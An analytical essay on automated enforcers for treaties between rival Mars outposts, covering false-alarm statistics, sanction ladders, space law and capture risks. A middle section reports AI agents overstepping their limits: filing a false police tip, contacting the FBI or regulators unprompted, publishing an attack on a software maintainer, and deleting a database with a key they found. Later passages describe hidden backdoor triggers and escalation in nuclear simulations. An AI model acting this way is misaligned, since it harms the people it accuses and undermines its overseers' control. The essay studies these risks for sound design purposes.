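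This is another version of the CAP problem. If a thief steals one of the commission's signing keys, the commission can revoke the key, but locks on Mars will keep accepting its signatures until the revocation notice arrives. Requiring signatures from several keys, kept in different places, would make a single theft much less useful.

A relay's owner can also delete or delay messages it can't read or forge, and can fill the relay's memory with junk to leave no room for them. If A owned the only relay, it could block a revocation and claim that the Sun had caused the outage. To guard against this, the two states could each own a relay and send every order through both. The enforcer could also acknowledge each order. If no receipt arrived within about 45 minutes, plus an allowance for the relays, the commission would know that something was wrong, but not whether the cause was a fault, a jammer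 or the enforcer itself. Wang lists cybersecurity among the unsolved problems for AI in space.

Even a perfectly secure network cannot protect a lock that checks signatures badly. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack on chips in which someone with physical access disturbs the voltage at the exact moment the chip checks a signature. If the chip has no protection against this, the check can wrongly succeed, and the chip then runs unapproved software. A's crew would have years alone with its own equipment to practise this attack on the locks.

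## Acting before a human can review

An automated enforcer can be wrong about what happened even when its locks are secure and its orders are genuine. Human review is timely if the decision arrives before the enforcer's action causes irreversible harm. In an emergency such as an air leak, the enforcer has to act on evidence that no person has checked.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose the enforcer checks a million events at A's outpost, such as a pump starting or a vehicle nearing the boundary, and one in 10,000 is a breach. Its sensor detects 99% of breaches and raises a false alarm for 0.1% of innocent events. It detects 99 of the 100 breaches but raises about 1,000 false alarms from the 999,900 innocent events. Only 99 of the roughly 1,099 alarms, or 9%, are real.

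In general, if *p* is the share of events that are breaches, *t* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is real is

*P* = *pt* / [*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

A second sensor of the same quality helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. An enforcer that acts only when both raise the alarm catches 98 of the 100 breaches and raises about one false alarm, so 99% of its alarms are real. But a dust storm might shake both sensors, or B might fake vibrations near both to get A's drill locked. This table shows how quickly such shared mistakes erase the benefit.

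| Chance that the second sensor repeats the first one's false alarm | Share of joint alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 99% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 100% | 9% |

A ground sensor and a power meter are less likely to share a fault than two ground sensors, so the two states should use a mix of instruments.

The result also depends on how common breaches are, which nobody can know before the outposts exist. With a single sensor, half of all alarms are real if one event in 1,000 is a breach, but only 1% are real if one event in 100,000 is. A and B would probably disagree about the rate, because each would trust itself more than its rival does.

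### When to act without waiting

Whether a 9% chance of a breach is enough depends on what the enforcer would do about it. Let *C* be the lasting harm of punishing an innocent party, and *H* the harm that a real breach does while everyone waits for a human. On average, acting costs (1 − *P*)*C* and waiting costs *PH*. Acting is better when

*P* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

Suppose a sensor reports during an outage that A is fuelling an uninspected rocket, and that letting it launch would do 4 units of harm. If the enforcer wrecks the fuel pump and the report is false, A may wait three years for another pump, which counts as 1 unit of harm. Wrecking the pump is therefore justified only if the report is at least 20% likely to be true. Wrongly locking the fuel valve does only 0.1 units of lasting harm, so the threshold for locking it is about 2.4%. If the report is 9% likely to be true, the enforcer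 is justified in locking the valve but not in wrecking the pump.

Adding up the harm across the million events leads to the same conclusion. Locking the valve at every alarm would do 100 units of harm through false alarms and prevent 396 units of harm from real breaches. Wrecking a pump at every alarm would do 1,000 units of harm to prevent the same 396.

Faster review makes it harder to justify acting alone, because *H* includes only the harm done during the wait. If illegal mining does 4 units of harm over 90 days, it does less than 0.004 units in two hours. Even for a lock that does only 0.1 units of harm, the threshold would be 96%, so the enforcer should ask Earth first.

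The formula assumes that the enforcer's action always stops the breach. If wrecking the pump worked only half the time, *H* would be 2 instead of 4 and the threshold would rise from 20% to 33%. *C* also has to include indirect harm, such as retaliation or a crew disconnecting its sensors after repeated false alarms.

A and B would have to agree on these numbers in advance, and small changes can affect whether a lock is justified. If A persuaded B that a wrongful lock does 0.4 units of harm, the threshold would be 9.1%, and the 9% alarm would fall just short of justifying a lock.

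### A ladder of sanctions

The two states could arrange the enforcer's responses as a ladder, with each higher rung requiring stronger evidence and more human involvement. The figures here are invented, and *H* is again 4.

| Response | *C* | Probability needed | Human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn both crews and save the evidence | 0.01 | 0.2% | Afterwards, at any time |
| Lock a fuel valve | 0.1 | 2.4% | At the outposts, within an hour |
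| Ground A's large rockets for a month | 0.5 | 11% | At the outposts, beforehand |
| Wreck the fuel pump | 1 | 20% | On Earth, beforehand |
| Cut power to an occupied building | 40 | 91% | The enforcer has no such power |

Reaching the confidence threshold for a power does not oblige the enforcer to use it. If locking the valve would stop the launch, the enforcer should do that and leave the pump alone, even when it is 99% sure. The enforcer does not have the last of these powers because its confidence may be wrong. For example, if two sensors share every fault, readings that seem to justify 99% confidence justify only 9%.

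One reviewer from each outpost could inspect the valve within the hour. Their inspection would help check the sensor readings because people and sensors make mistakes for different reasons. If the reviewers disagreed, a fuel lock could stay in place until the commission on Earth decided, but a lock that affected heat or air would open at once. After the review, either side could appeal to the commission.

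An appeal is only useful if the commission can find out why the enforcer acted. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* discusses the same need for military satellite networks, where software decides within milliseconds whose traffic to slow down. It recommends three records for each decision:

- what the system observed and how confident it was, so that a reviewer can tell a bad decision from bad information;
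- which options it considered and how it scored them;
- which version of the model was running.

The essay warns against asking a second model to explain the decision afterwards, because the explanation may be plausible but untrue. It also recommends naming an authority who can override the system and compensating companies that lose revenue when someone else gets priority.

Compensation for mistakes on Mars could come from a fund on Earth that both states pay into. If a false alarm made A miss a launch window, the fund would pay without A having to prove fault. Compensation lowers *C* by reducing the lasting harm of a mistake, so the enforcer can act on weaker evidence. This doesn't apply when the mistake kills someone. If the payments were too generous, A might gain by behaving suspiciously on purpose.

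### Two accidents and a near miss

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the jet as a missile homing on the battery's radar, and the jet's signal identifying it as friendly was not working. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they relied on the computer's classification. A British military inquiry later found that the computer's criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad.

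Another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. According to the military analyst Paul Scharre, the battery was in automatic mode with its launchers on standby, and it fired when its crew followed an order to make the launchers ready.

The Pentagon's Defense Science Board later pointed out that real targets had been rare. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights and Iraq launched nine ballistic missile attacks, or roughly one attack for every 4,500 friendly flights. With dozens of batteries tracking aircraft, even a very small error rate was likely to lead to a death.

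Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, had more time and used it differently. On 26 September 1983, he was on duty when a new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar showed no missiles. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

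Petrov's reasoning was similar to the formula for *P*. A surprise attack with five missiles was so unlikely that one sensor's report couldn't make it probable, and a different kind of sensor gave a conflicting reading. The case is weaker evidence than people sometimes claim, though, because Petrov had no authority to launch missiles and his superiors might also have dismissed the warning.

Human review caught the machine's error in 1983 but not in the Tornado shootdown, where a person also made the final decision. Petrov had several minutes, a second source of information and a reason to doubt the machine. A reviewer on Mars with 60 seconds and only the enforcer's own screen would be in a position more like the Patriot crew's.

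### AI agents that accused people or acted on their own

A simple lock would make simple mistakes, but an enforcer built on a language model could also misread a situation entirely. AI agents have already taken drastic action on bad evidence.

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), language models ran a simulated vending-machine business that paid a fee of $2 a day. In one run, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated orders as delivered before they had arrived and could not restock the machine. It then announced that the business had closed, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee kept appearing. The same model earned the most on average over its five runs, ahead of a human player, so a good average didn't rule out an occasional collapse.

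A newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false report to real police during an automated test. On 18 July 2026, it came across a Philadelphia police webpage about an unsolved homicide. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled "someone matching the description" near the scene. It had seen nobody, and the page contained no description. The model's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

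The police system flagged the tip as spam, so nobody investigated it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October. That was 81 days after the tip, which shows that review can be slow even when no signal has to cross space, because nobody is looking.

Claude Opus 4 had much better evidence in a simulated drug company, where it found documents showing that executives planned to hide deaths in a clinical trial. It emailed American regulators and a news outlet before the user could intervene. Its instructions had told it to act boldly in service of its values. Anthropic says such whistleblowing is perhaps appropriate in principle, but warns that it could go wrong if a model receives incomplete or misleading information. A classifier found that Claude Opus 4 took a surprising,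 high-impact action without a direct request in 58 of 414 test conversations, compared with 36 for Claude Sonnet 4. These tests were designed to provoke unusual behaviour, and not every action was an accusation.

Other agents have harmed people or companies without such instructions, as far as anyone has reported. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Matplotlib charting software, rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* reports that the agent researched his background and published an attack on his character. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) adds that the post accused Shambaugh of prejudice. Nobody had identified the agent's owner when Shambaugh wrote his account, so a person may have influenced the agent more than it seemed.

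In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, deleted the company's main database while trying to fix a login problem. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the agent used an access key it had found in an unrelated file. An enforcer on Mars should not have access to such keys, which is another reason to build the limits on its authority into the switches and valves.

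A false accusation can also lead an agent to damage correct work. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested AI agents by wrongly telling them that they had made a mistake. In the worst case, the agents damaged correct work in 60% of runs. Weaker models tended to admit to the supposed mistake and then do the damage, while stronger ones often did it after finding evidence that the work was right. Making agents check live evidence before acting cut the harm by 74%. Likewise, if B complains that A's drill is over the line, the enforcer should have to take a new measurement before acting, in case the complaint is false.

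These cases don't show how often AI agents go wrong, because nobody has counted the uneventful runs. An enforcer's designers could address the causes of these failures, such as a gap in the instructions, access to too many tools or an accusation that nobody checked.

### AI models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and then chose a public signal and a secret action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to full nuclear war.

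The models escalated readily. Claude used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. None ever chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing. After the 268 nuclear threats or attacks whose outcomes Payne could trace, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time.

Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons, which it did in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so they cannot isolate the effect of the deadlines. An enforcer whose lease was about to expire would also face a deadline, so its designers should test it under that condition.

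The simulation also included accidents, which occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more violent one. It told only that model about the accident. Models reached full nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents caused the other two after GPT-5.2 had chosen something slightly less extreme. Opponents could not tell an accident from a deliberate attack, and some models tried to exploit their own accidents by seeming unpredictable.

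Payne's result is direct evidence about how language models behave in simulated wars, but much weaker evidence about enforcers. The models were playing to win, and the designers had given them the option of using nuclear weapons. No human players took part for comparison, and newer models have since replaced all three that were tested. An enforcer that can only close valves could not behave as these models did, which is a good reason to limit an enforcer's powers instead of relying on its judgement.

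*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models with single questions instead of games. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by varying the country and the wording. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers in favor of threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

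The models gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation prompts, though the researchers had shuffled the options and used a setting that allows some randomness. An enforcer this inconsistent might lock A's valve one day and fail to act on identical evidence the next. The commission could run the model several times and let it act only when all the answers agreed, but this would not prevent a mistake that the model makes every time.

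Seven of the eight models also chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues point out that such differences may be strategically appropriate. The differences would be harder to defend in an enforcer that is supposed to treat A and B alike. One test would be to swap the names of the two outposts in a simulated dispute and see whether the decision changes.

### Two enforcers facing each other

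If A and B can't agree on a joint enforcer, each may install its own. A false alarm could then set off a cycle of retaliation between the two machines. For example, B's enforcer might wrongly detect a breach and lock a valve on a shared pipeline. A's enforcer would treat the lock as a breach and respond, and B's enforcer would respond to that.

Suppose each response does *k* times as much harm as the one before it. After *n* more responses, a first response of size *s* has grown to

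*s* × *k*ⁿ.

If *k* is 1.5, the responses to a wrongful lock of 0.1 units escalate past 40 units, the level of cutting power to an occupied building, after 15 more responses. At ten seconds each, those 15 responses take two and a half minutes. The first report would still be on its way to Earth, even with Mars at its nearest.

If *k* is below 1, the exchange dies out. At *k* = 0.8, all the responses together do only five times as much harm as the first. The two states might therefore require each enforcer to respond with less force than it has suffered. But if each overestimated the harm to its own side by 30%, *k* would be 0.8 × 1.3, or 1.04, and the exchange would grow again.

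In 2011, two Amazon booksellers' pricing programs raised the price of a textbook on flies past $23 million before anyone stepped in. One program set its price at about 1.27 times the rival's, while the rival's program set its price at 0.998 times the first seller's. Each rule was harmless by itself, but together they raised the price by about 27% per round.

A and B could break the cycle by having each enforcer sign its sanctions and attach the evidence, so that the other would recognise a locked valve as a sanction rather than sabotage. They could also limit each enforcer to one automatic response per incident and leave any further response to people at the outposts.

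A could exploit that limit by provoking B into using its one response on something trivial, then attacking. Purely protective actions, such as sealing off B's own leaking room, should therefore not count towards the limit.

The enforcers could also send each other an "accident" message. But a cheat can send the same one after a deliberate attack, so the message would help only if sealed records backed it up.

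### The argument over autonomous weapons

Governments have argued for years over whether machines should be able to select and attack targets without a human decision. The debate is mostly about killing people in war, so it applies most directly to an enforcer that can use force. An enforcer that only withholds power raises the same issue if someone depends on that power for heat.

Supporters of autonomy say that a human decision may come too late. The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027* describes a hypothetical American warning satellite with seconds to avoid an approaching attacker. The essay attributes the problem to the "massive" signal delay to geosynchronous orbit, but that delay is only about 0.12 seconds. Human review takes longer because someone has to study the threat and get approval. The case for autonomy is stronger when an enemy jams the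 link, and stronger still on Mars, where the signal delay is long.

The same essay proposes limiting machines with fixed thresholds for independent action and tamper-proof records that commanders can audit once the link returns. This is close to a lease with later review. The review holds someone accountable for a mistake, but it cannot reverse a death.

Opponents want to restrict machines that can kill without human control or accountability before they are too common to regulate. False alarms like those that led to the Patriot shootdowns support their case, and so does the danger of escalation. Payne cites the scholar James Johnson's warning that faster decisions, and reasoning outsiders can't follow, could undermine the careful signalling that keeps nuclear rivals from war.

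Handing control to a machine could also make a threat more convincing, because nobody can persuade the machine not to carry it out. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz which found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible for this reason. An enforcer that always locks the valve might deter A better than a person who could relent, but nobody could persuade it to hold off after a false alarm either.

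Governments accept some human control in principle. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. American policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels" of human judgement over the use of force, a standard that leaves room to argue about how much is appropriate.

UN talks in Geneva produced a compromise on 21 November 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The talks took place under a convention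 whose 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them could have blocked a stronger text.

A and B might find it easier to agree, since only two states would have to sign and neither would yet have weapons on Mars to give up. They could let the enforcer lock equipment and protect crews on its own, but require a person at the outpost to approve anything likely to injure someone. Verifying that the approval step was still in place would be difficult, because a software update could remove it without changing the machine's appearance.

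The promise would be hardest to keep if a heavy vehicle from A's outpost drove at B's living quarters at night and the enforcer could stop it only by ramming it. A supporter of autonomy would let the enforcer ram it, because B's crew would die before anyone woke up. An opponent would answer that the driver may be unconscious or fleeing a fire, and that sensors outside the cab cannot detect either. A and B could mostly avoid this choice by building a ditch or wall around each outpost, which would stop the vehicle whatever the driver intended.

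## Who commands the enforcer, in law and in fact

The Outer Space Treaty does not mention automated enforcers, but several of its articles would apply to one. It forbids military fortifications on other worlds, so a ditch or wall between two outposts on Mars could raise a legal problem. Haqq-Misra counts 115 parties to the treaty, including every spacefaring state. The United Nations (2002) has published the treaty with the Liability Convention, which covers compensation for damage.

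### What the Outer Space Treaty allows

Under Article II, no state may acquire territory in space "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". A machine that kept everyone out of B's safety zone would come close to doing that. *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024), a working-group report from the International Institute of Space Law, concludes that states may not use AI to set up a perimeter and control who enters, except in safety zones that involve no claim to the land. The enforcer could lawfully hold A to its promise to stay out of B's zone, but not lock out a third state, C, which has made no such promise and has a right of free access under Article I.

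B cannot own the ground in its zone, so the enforcer would not be guarding B's property. Lawyers disagree about whether anyone may keep what they dig up, although the United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates, Japan and Brazil have passed laws that let companies do so. If A drills in B's zone, its offence is breaking the agreement, which also gives the enforcer its authority.

Whether an armed enforcer could be lawful depends on Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty, which bans weapons of mass destruction throughout space and reserves other worlds "exclusively for peaceful purposes". It forbids military bases, weapons tests and military manoeuvres there, but does not expressly forbid guns. It also permits equipment necessary for peaceful exploration, and Haqq-Misra finds little precedent on whether a defensive weapon could qualify.

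A and B's armed enforcer would look much like a military installation, because it would be a permanent machine built to fire on a rival's vehicles. Its owners could not legally test it on Mars, though they could argue that it kept the peace between two civilian outposts. The ditch is probably lawful, since it would be a safety barrier that both sides had agreed to. An enforcer that only locks valves avoids most of these legal doubts.

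Article VI makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space and requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of them. If "continuing" meant watching at every moment, every company on Mars would be unsupervised during a solar conjunction. A government could meet a looser standard, under which it sets conditions, receives reports and corrects violations, despite an outage of a few weeks. Some governments already supervise loosely. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, licenses launches and re-entries but says it does not generally supervise crewed missions in between. Haqq-Misra doubts that governments could monitor a Mars settlement continuously and expects the first missions to establish what counts as supervision. An automated enforcer might help a government meet its duty to supervise, because it would keep checking whether the company was meeting the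 government's conditions while the link was down.

The duty falls on the "appropriate" state, a term the treaty does not define. The International Institute of Space Law describes a hypothetical satellite operated by one state, using AI from a company in a second state and computers in two other states. One member of the working group thought the developer's state could be responsible, since it may be the only one able to supervise software that needs updates. Others preferred the state that deploys and controls the satellite. If a company in C maintained the Mars enforcer, C might therefore share responsibility for what the enforcer did to A.

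A and B would still be responsible for the enforcer if they gave it to their joint commission. When an international organization acts in space, Article VI holds both the organization and its participating states responsible.

### One state's machine and another state's equipment

Under Article VIII, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it and its personnel, on Mars as well as in flight. B therefore has no general right to use its machine to switch off A's drill or detain one of A's miners.

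B might still rely on general international law, which also applies in space. A state that suffers a breach can respond with a countermeasure, an act that would otherwise be illegal. It must be proportionate, avoid force and be reversible as far as possible, and the injured state normally has to demand compliance first. These conditions rule out ramming a vehicle but could allow locking a fuel valve. B would act at its own risk, because a countermeasure is illegal if there was no breach. If only 9% of the enforcer's alarms corresponded to real breaches, most of its sanctions would be illegal.

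A's consent is a safer legal basis. A and B could agree that the enforcer may lock a valve whenever the evidence passes a set threshold, which would make the lock lawful even if the alarm was false.

Article XII's right to visit A's installations would let B check the locks, though A would know when to expect the inspectors. Haqq-Misra points out that the article mentions visits but not remote monitoring. B would probably need separate permission to leave sensors in A's mine.

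### Who pays for a wrongful sanction

Suppose the enforcer locks A's fuel valve by mistake and A's rocket misses its launch window. The delay could cost A a lot of money without injuring anyone or damaging any property. A may then get no compensation under the Liability Convention, which defines damage as death, injury, impaired health, or loss of or damage to property.

If the enforcer wrecks A's fuel pump, A has to prove fault to get compensation. States are liable for harm their space objects cause on the surface of the Earth even if nobody was careless, but elsewhere they are liable only if they or people they are responsible for were at fault. The International Institute of Space Law expects AI to make fault harder to prove, because lawyers have not settled whether to blame the operator or the developer for a machine's own decision.

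Sometimes nobody will be at fault for a mistaken enforcement. If the two states have agreed that a 20% chance of a breach justifies wrecking a pump, up to 80% of the wrecked pumps could belong to an innocent party. A no-fault compensation fund would cover these mistakes better than the convention does.

The convention's rule for damage away from Earth covers only spacecraft and the people and property on board, which leaves out a miner walking outside. The International Institute of Space Law notes that the Outer Space Treaty's liability article is broader and would protect an astronaut on a spacewalk, so the miner could probably rely on that.

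Ownership of the enforcer matters too. Several states can launch an object together, but only one of them registers it.

| Who launches the enforcer | Who has legal control | If it wrongly wrecks A's pump |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | A, which could switch it off | A bears its own loss |
| B alone | B, whose machine then operates inside A's outpost | A can claim from B if it proves fault |
| A and B together | Whichever registers it, within limits they agree | A's claim against B may fail |
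| A neutral state | The neutral state | A can claim from that state if it proves fault |

A joint launch makes A one of the states liable for the machine that harmed it, even though this seems the fairest arrangement. The convention also excludes claims for harm to a launching state's own nationals, which could leave an injured member of A's crew without a remedy. A and B would need to settle compensation in their own agreement.

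Claims are also slow. A would first negotiate with B through diplomats for up to a year. Either side could then request a three-member Claims Commission. Choosing its chair could take six months and reaching a decision another year, about two and a half years in total. The decision would bind B only if both states had agreed that it would. Otherwise it would be a recommendation.

### The space station commander

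The commander of the International Space Station is the closest existing case of a local enforcer in space. The station's founding treaty, the *Agreement among the Government of Canada, Governments of Member States* (1998), lets each partner keep jurisdiction over its own modules and nationals. But the partners agreed to follow shared procedures in exercising that jurisdiction, and each must approve a common Code of Conduct before it sends any crew.

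The code appears in *Space Flight*, a part of the US Code of Federal Regulations. The commander can come from any partner state and enforces safety, security and rescue procedures on behalf of all the partners. The commander may use "any reasonable and necessary means" to keep order and protect the crew and equipment. This authority covers every module and crew member, and also personal belongings if safety requires it.

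A Flight Director on the ground is in charge of the mission. The commander can change the crew's routine without asking in an emergency, but otherwise carries out the Flight Director's plan. Flight Rules settle many decisions before the mission so that the crew and the ground have less to discuss during it. Any issue about the commander's use of authority must go to the Flight Director "as soon as practicable". The station therefore already has a form of local action followed by review from Earth.

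The code does not mention physical force. *Authority and responsibility of the NASA Commander*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows it on other NASA missions, but *14 C.F.R. § 1214.700* excludes missions related to the station. The station's own disciplinary policy is administrative. An astronaut who breaks the code may lose future flights, for example. Losing future flights would matter little to a settler who never expected to leave Mars.

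A and B could copy the shared code, the decisions made in advance and the duty to report. The commander's broad powers would be harder to copy. The Flight Director can object to an order almost immediately, and the crew can return to Earth within hours, so any abuse of those powers would probably not last long. On Mars, a report due "as soon as practicable" might have to wait until after a conjunction. The commander's job is also to keep a cooperating crew safe, and no commander has had to hold one partner to a treaty against its will.

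### Whether states would accept a new authority

Haqq-Misra doubts that states will create a powerful new authority for space. He proposes three constraints, based on earlier treaties:

- Some or all of the major spacefaring states will oppose new international organizations with jurisdiction over space.
- Spacefaring states will not all accept rules that require them to share resources.
- New space treaties will not attract enough of these states to matter as international law.

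Haqq-Misra's evidence includes the Law of the Sea Convention. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela have not joined it, partly because it created an authority to govern the use of the deep seabed. The Moon Agreement of 1979 called the Moon's resources "the common heritage of mankind" and provided for an international body to govern them. Haqq-Misra counts seventeen parties to the agreement, none of which can launch spacecraft. He calls the constraints a working hypothesis and accepts that the future could be different.

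Supporters of new institutions argue that Mars would be hard to police from Earth and that settlers may resent rules made by people on another planet. Liability is also a weak deterrent to a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed everything the offender owns. Mars might therefore need its own courts and enforcement, and perhaps its own laws. Supporters would build on existing treaties and national laws, and change the new institutions as people learned what worked. They don't expect each planet to have a single government.

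In *Brightening the Skies*, Crawford also defends new institutions, in reply to Daniel Deudney's argument that some kinds of space expansion are too dangerous to attempt. Crawford thinks suitable institutions could reduce many of those dangers and make tyranny in space settlements less likely.

Companies may try to make the rules if governments don't. SpaceX's terms for its Starlink internet service call Mars "a free planet" and leave disputes there to "self-governing principles". But a contract between a company and its customers cannot override Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, so a government on Earth would still be responsible for the company.

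Haqq-Misra's constraints are most persuasive against a worldwide authority. A and B need only each other's consent, and they could keep their jurisdiction while giving a commission a short list of powers. The space station partners, including the United States and Russia, accepted something similar in 1998. But A and B would have to allow for one of them leaving. A state can withdraw from the Outer Space Treaty on one year's notice, and inspectors might need longer than that to reach Mars.

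### How someone could capture the enforcer

Legal authority over the enforcer is useful only if the people who hold it can control the machine in practice. Capture means that one party to the agreement or an outsider gains control of the enforcer meant to bind all the parties.

The builder has the first opportunity to control the enforcer. Software needs updates, and whoever can send them may be able to send an instruction to ignore A's breaches. The builder could also hide an override that stays inactive until a crisis, so years of fair decisions would not prove its absence. In an AI system, the developers could train the model to activate the override when it receives a rare phrase, and testers would be unlikely to find it unless they guessed the phrase.

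People living on Mars have more time and better access to the enforcer. Tamper-resistant hardware would slow a direct attack, but A's crew might not need to attack it. Somebody has to clean the enforcer's cameras, replace its batteries and repair its sensors, and if A's crew does this work, it can leave the sensor at its own mine until last.

The two crews might also capture the enforcer together. After ten years as neighbours, they could trade, intermarry and come to resent the commission on Earth. An enforcer designed to catch one side cheating the other might not detect false readings that both had agreed to feed it. If the commission noticed and let the enforcer's lease expire, the commission would lose its means of enforcement, and a replacement could take three years to arrive.

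In *Characterizing Future Authoritarian Governance in the Space Domain* (2024), the political scientist Waller argues that charters written by companies before settlement are unlikely to survive for long, because their sponsors could not easily reach the settlement during a crisis or power struggle. He compares early settlements to the British and Dutch East India Companies, which governed territory and used force far from the governments that had chartered them.

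Outsiders may find it easier to attack the commission than the enforcer. They could bribe an official on Earth or break into a computer to steal the commission's signing keys. A third state might only want to start a fight between the two rivals, and could do so by locking B's valves in a way that made A look guilty. The International Institute of Space Law asks whether the state that hosts an AI system would be liable if an adversary took control of it, but does not answer.

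### Air, water and power

Someone who captured a machine that can only stop a drill would gain an unfair advantage in mining, but if the machine also controlled air, water or power, its captor could threaten everyone who depends on them. The captor would rarely have to carry out the threat, because people would avoid displeasing someone who can close their air valve.

The astrobiologist Charles Cockell's *An essay on extraterrestrial liberty* (2008) argues that lethal surroundings will force settlers to accept more safety rules than people do anywhere on Earth, even in the polar regions, and that settlers will depend on one another so closely that they will be easy to control. His *Essay on the Causes and Consequences of Extraterrestrial Tyranny* adds isolation and the technical design of early settlements to the causes of tyranny.

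Space Settlement Progress' *Freedom Engineering in Space* summarises a later talk in which Cockell warned that physical conditions in settlements would restrict people's movement and that someone could exploit this. A central oxygen plant would make such exploitation easier. In *Extraterrestrial dictatorship or democracy?*, Reed (2019) expects private companies to produce air and water with robots and algorithms. If so, an automated enforcer might need only a software connection to the plant to gain power over everyone the plant supplied.

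An enforcer could acquire such power gradually, through changes that each have a plausible safety reason. Suppose it begins with a switch on A's drill, to protect a mining boundary. After someone sabotages a pump, the two states connect the enforcer to the pumps so that it can isolate damaged ones. Later, a strike by technicians threatens the air supply, and the states let the enforcer break the strike by locking the technicians out of the control room.

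Waller uses the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit, voice and loyalty to explain why people might be unable to resist. Unhappy members of a group can leave, complain or put up with things. Settlers on Mars cannot easily leave, and complaining is risky because a dispute that gets out of hand in a place Cockell calls "instantaneously lethal" could kill everyone. Most would therefore have a strong reason to stay loyal.

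He adds two other reasons to expect authoritarian rule. The first settlements will probably have a chain of command, as other space missions do, and the companies that sponsor them are also hierarchies. He describes three forms that such rule might take:

| Form of rule | Who decides | Who might control the enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Militarized | A commander at the top of a strict hierarchy | The commander |
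| Exclusive oligarchy | A small council of senior officers | Whoever on the council runs the power and air plants |
| Vocational corporatism | Leaders who negotiate with representatives of each profession | The technicians who maintain it |

The last column is an extrapolation, since Waller does not discuss automated enforcers. He considers an oligarchy the most plausible of the three.

His prediction is less dramatic than it sounds, because he classifies any political order that is not an electoral democracy as authoritarian. An ordinary ship's crew would count as authoritarian if it were a political community. His prediction also concerns settlements of tens to hundreds of people, and he accepts that skilled settlers would be hard to replace and could bargain for a say.

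Cockell's evidence is also indirect. He explains on Page 99 Test (2022) that he draws on places where people depend heavily on one another, such as Israeli kibbutzim and Scottish islands. These places are useful for studying pressure to conform, but kibbutz members traditionally voted on decisions and could leave. Neither author can show how likely tyranny is. Their arguments still give designers reason to be very careful about connecting an enforcer to anything people need to stay alive.

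### Four safeguards and their weaknesses

The two states could put the enforcer under joint custody, so that no one person or government could command it alone. Suppose that each keyholder has a 5% chance of falling under a captor's control and a 10% chance of being unavailable when the enforcer needs an order. If these chances are independent, the results are:

| Keys needed | Chance that a captor controls the enforcer | Chance that nobody can send a legitimate order |
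|---|---|---|
| One key, one holder | 5% | 10% |
| Both of two | 0.25% | 19% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 2.8% |

Three keyholders do well on both measures only if the chances are independent. If all three live on Mars and breathe air from the same plant, whoever controls the plant can threaten all three at once. Keeping two of the keys on Earth would prevent this, except for orders too urgent to wait for a message from Earth.

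Both states could also insist on reading the enforcer's code. They would spot crude overrides, and each could build the program separately and check that the results matched. But the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that the tool that turns code into a working program can insert a secret override that appears nowhere in the code. An AI model is even harder to inspect, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read like ordinary instructions. Sharing the code would also help A look for loopholes.

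Separate control of life support would limit the damage from a capture. Ground Based Space Matters' *Freedom Engineering* (2021) reports Cockell's suggestion that engineers consider liberty when they analyse a design for hazards. This could mean dividing oxygen production among many small units, so that nobody could cut off everyone's air. His *Liberty and the Limits to the Extraterrestrial State* calls for institutions that encourage competition and break up monopolies, and presents oxygen as the clearest case.

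Small units could cost more to ship and maintain than one large plant. They would also make A harder to police, because an enforcer that withholds supplies has less leverage over an outpost with many independent sources of air and power. Giving each outpost its own plant would protect A's crew from B and from the enforcer, but not from A's own commander. Protection from the commander would require several sources within the outpost, controlled by different people.

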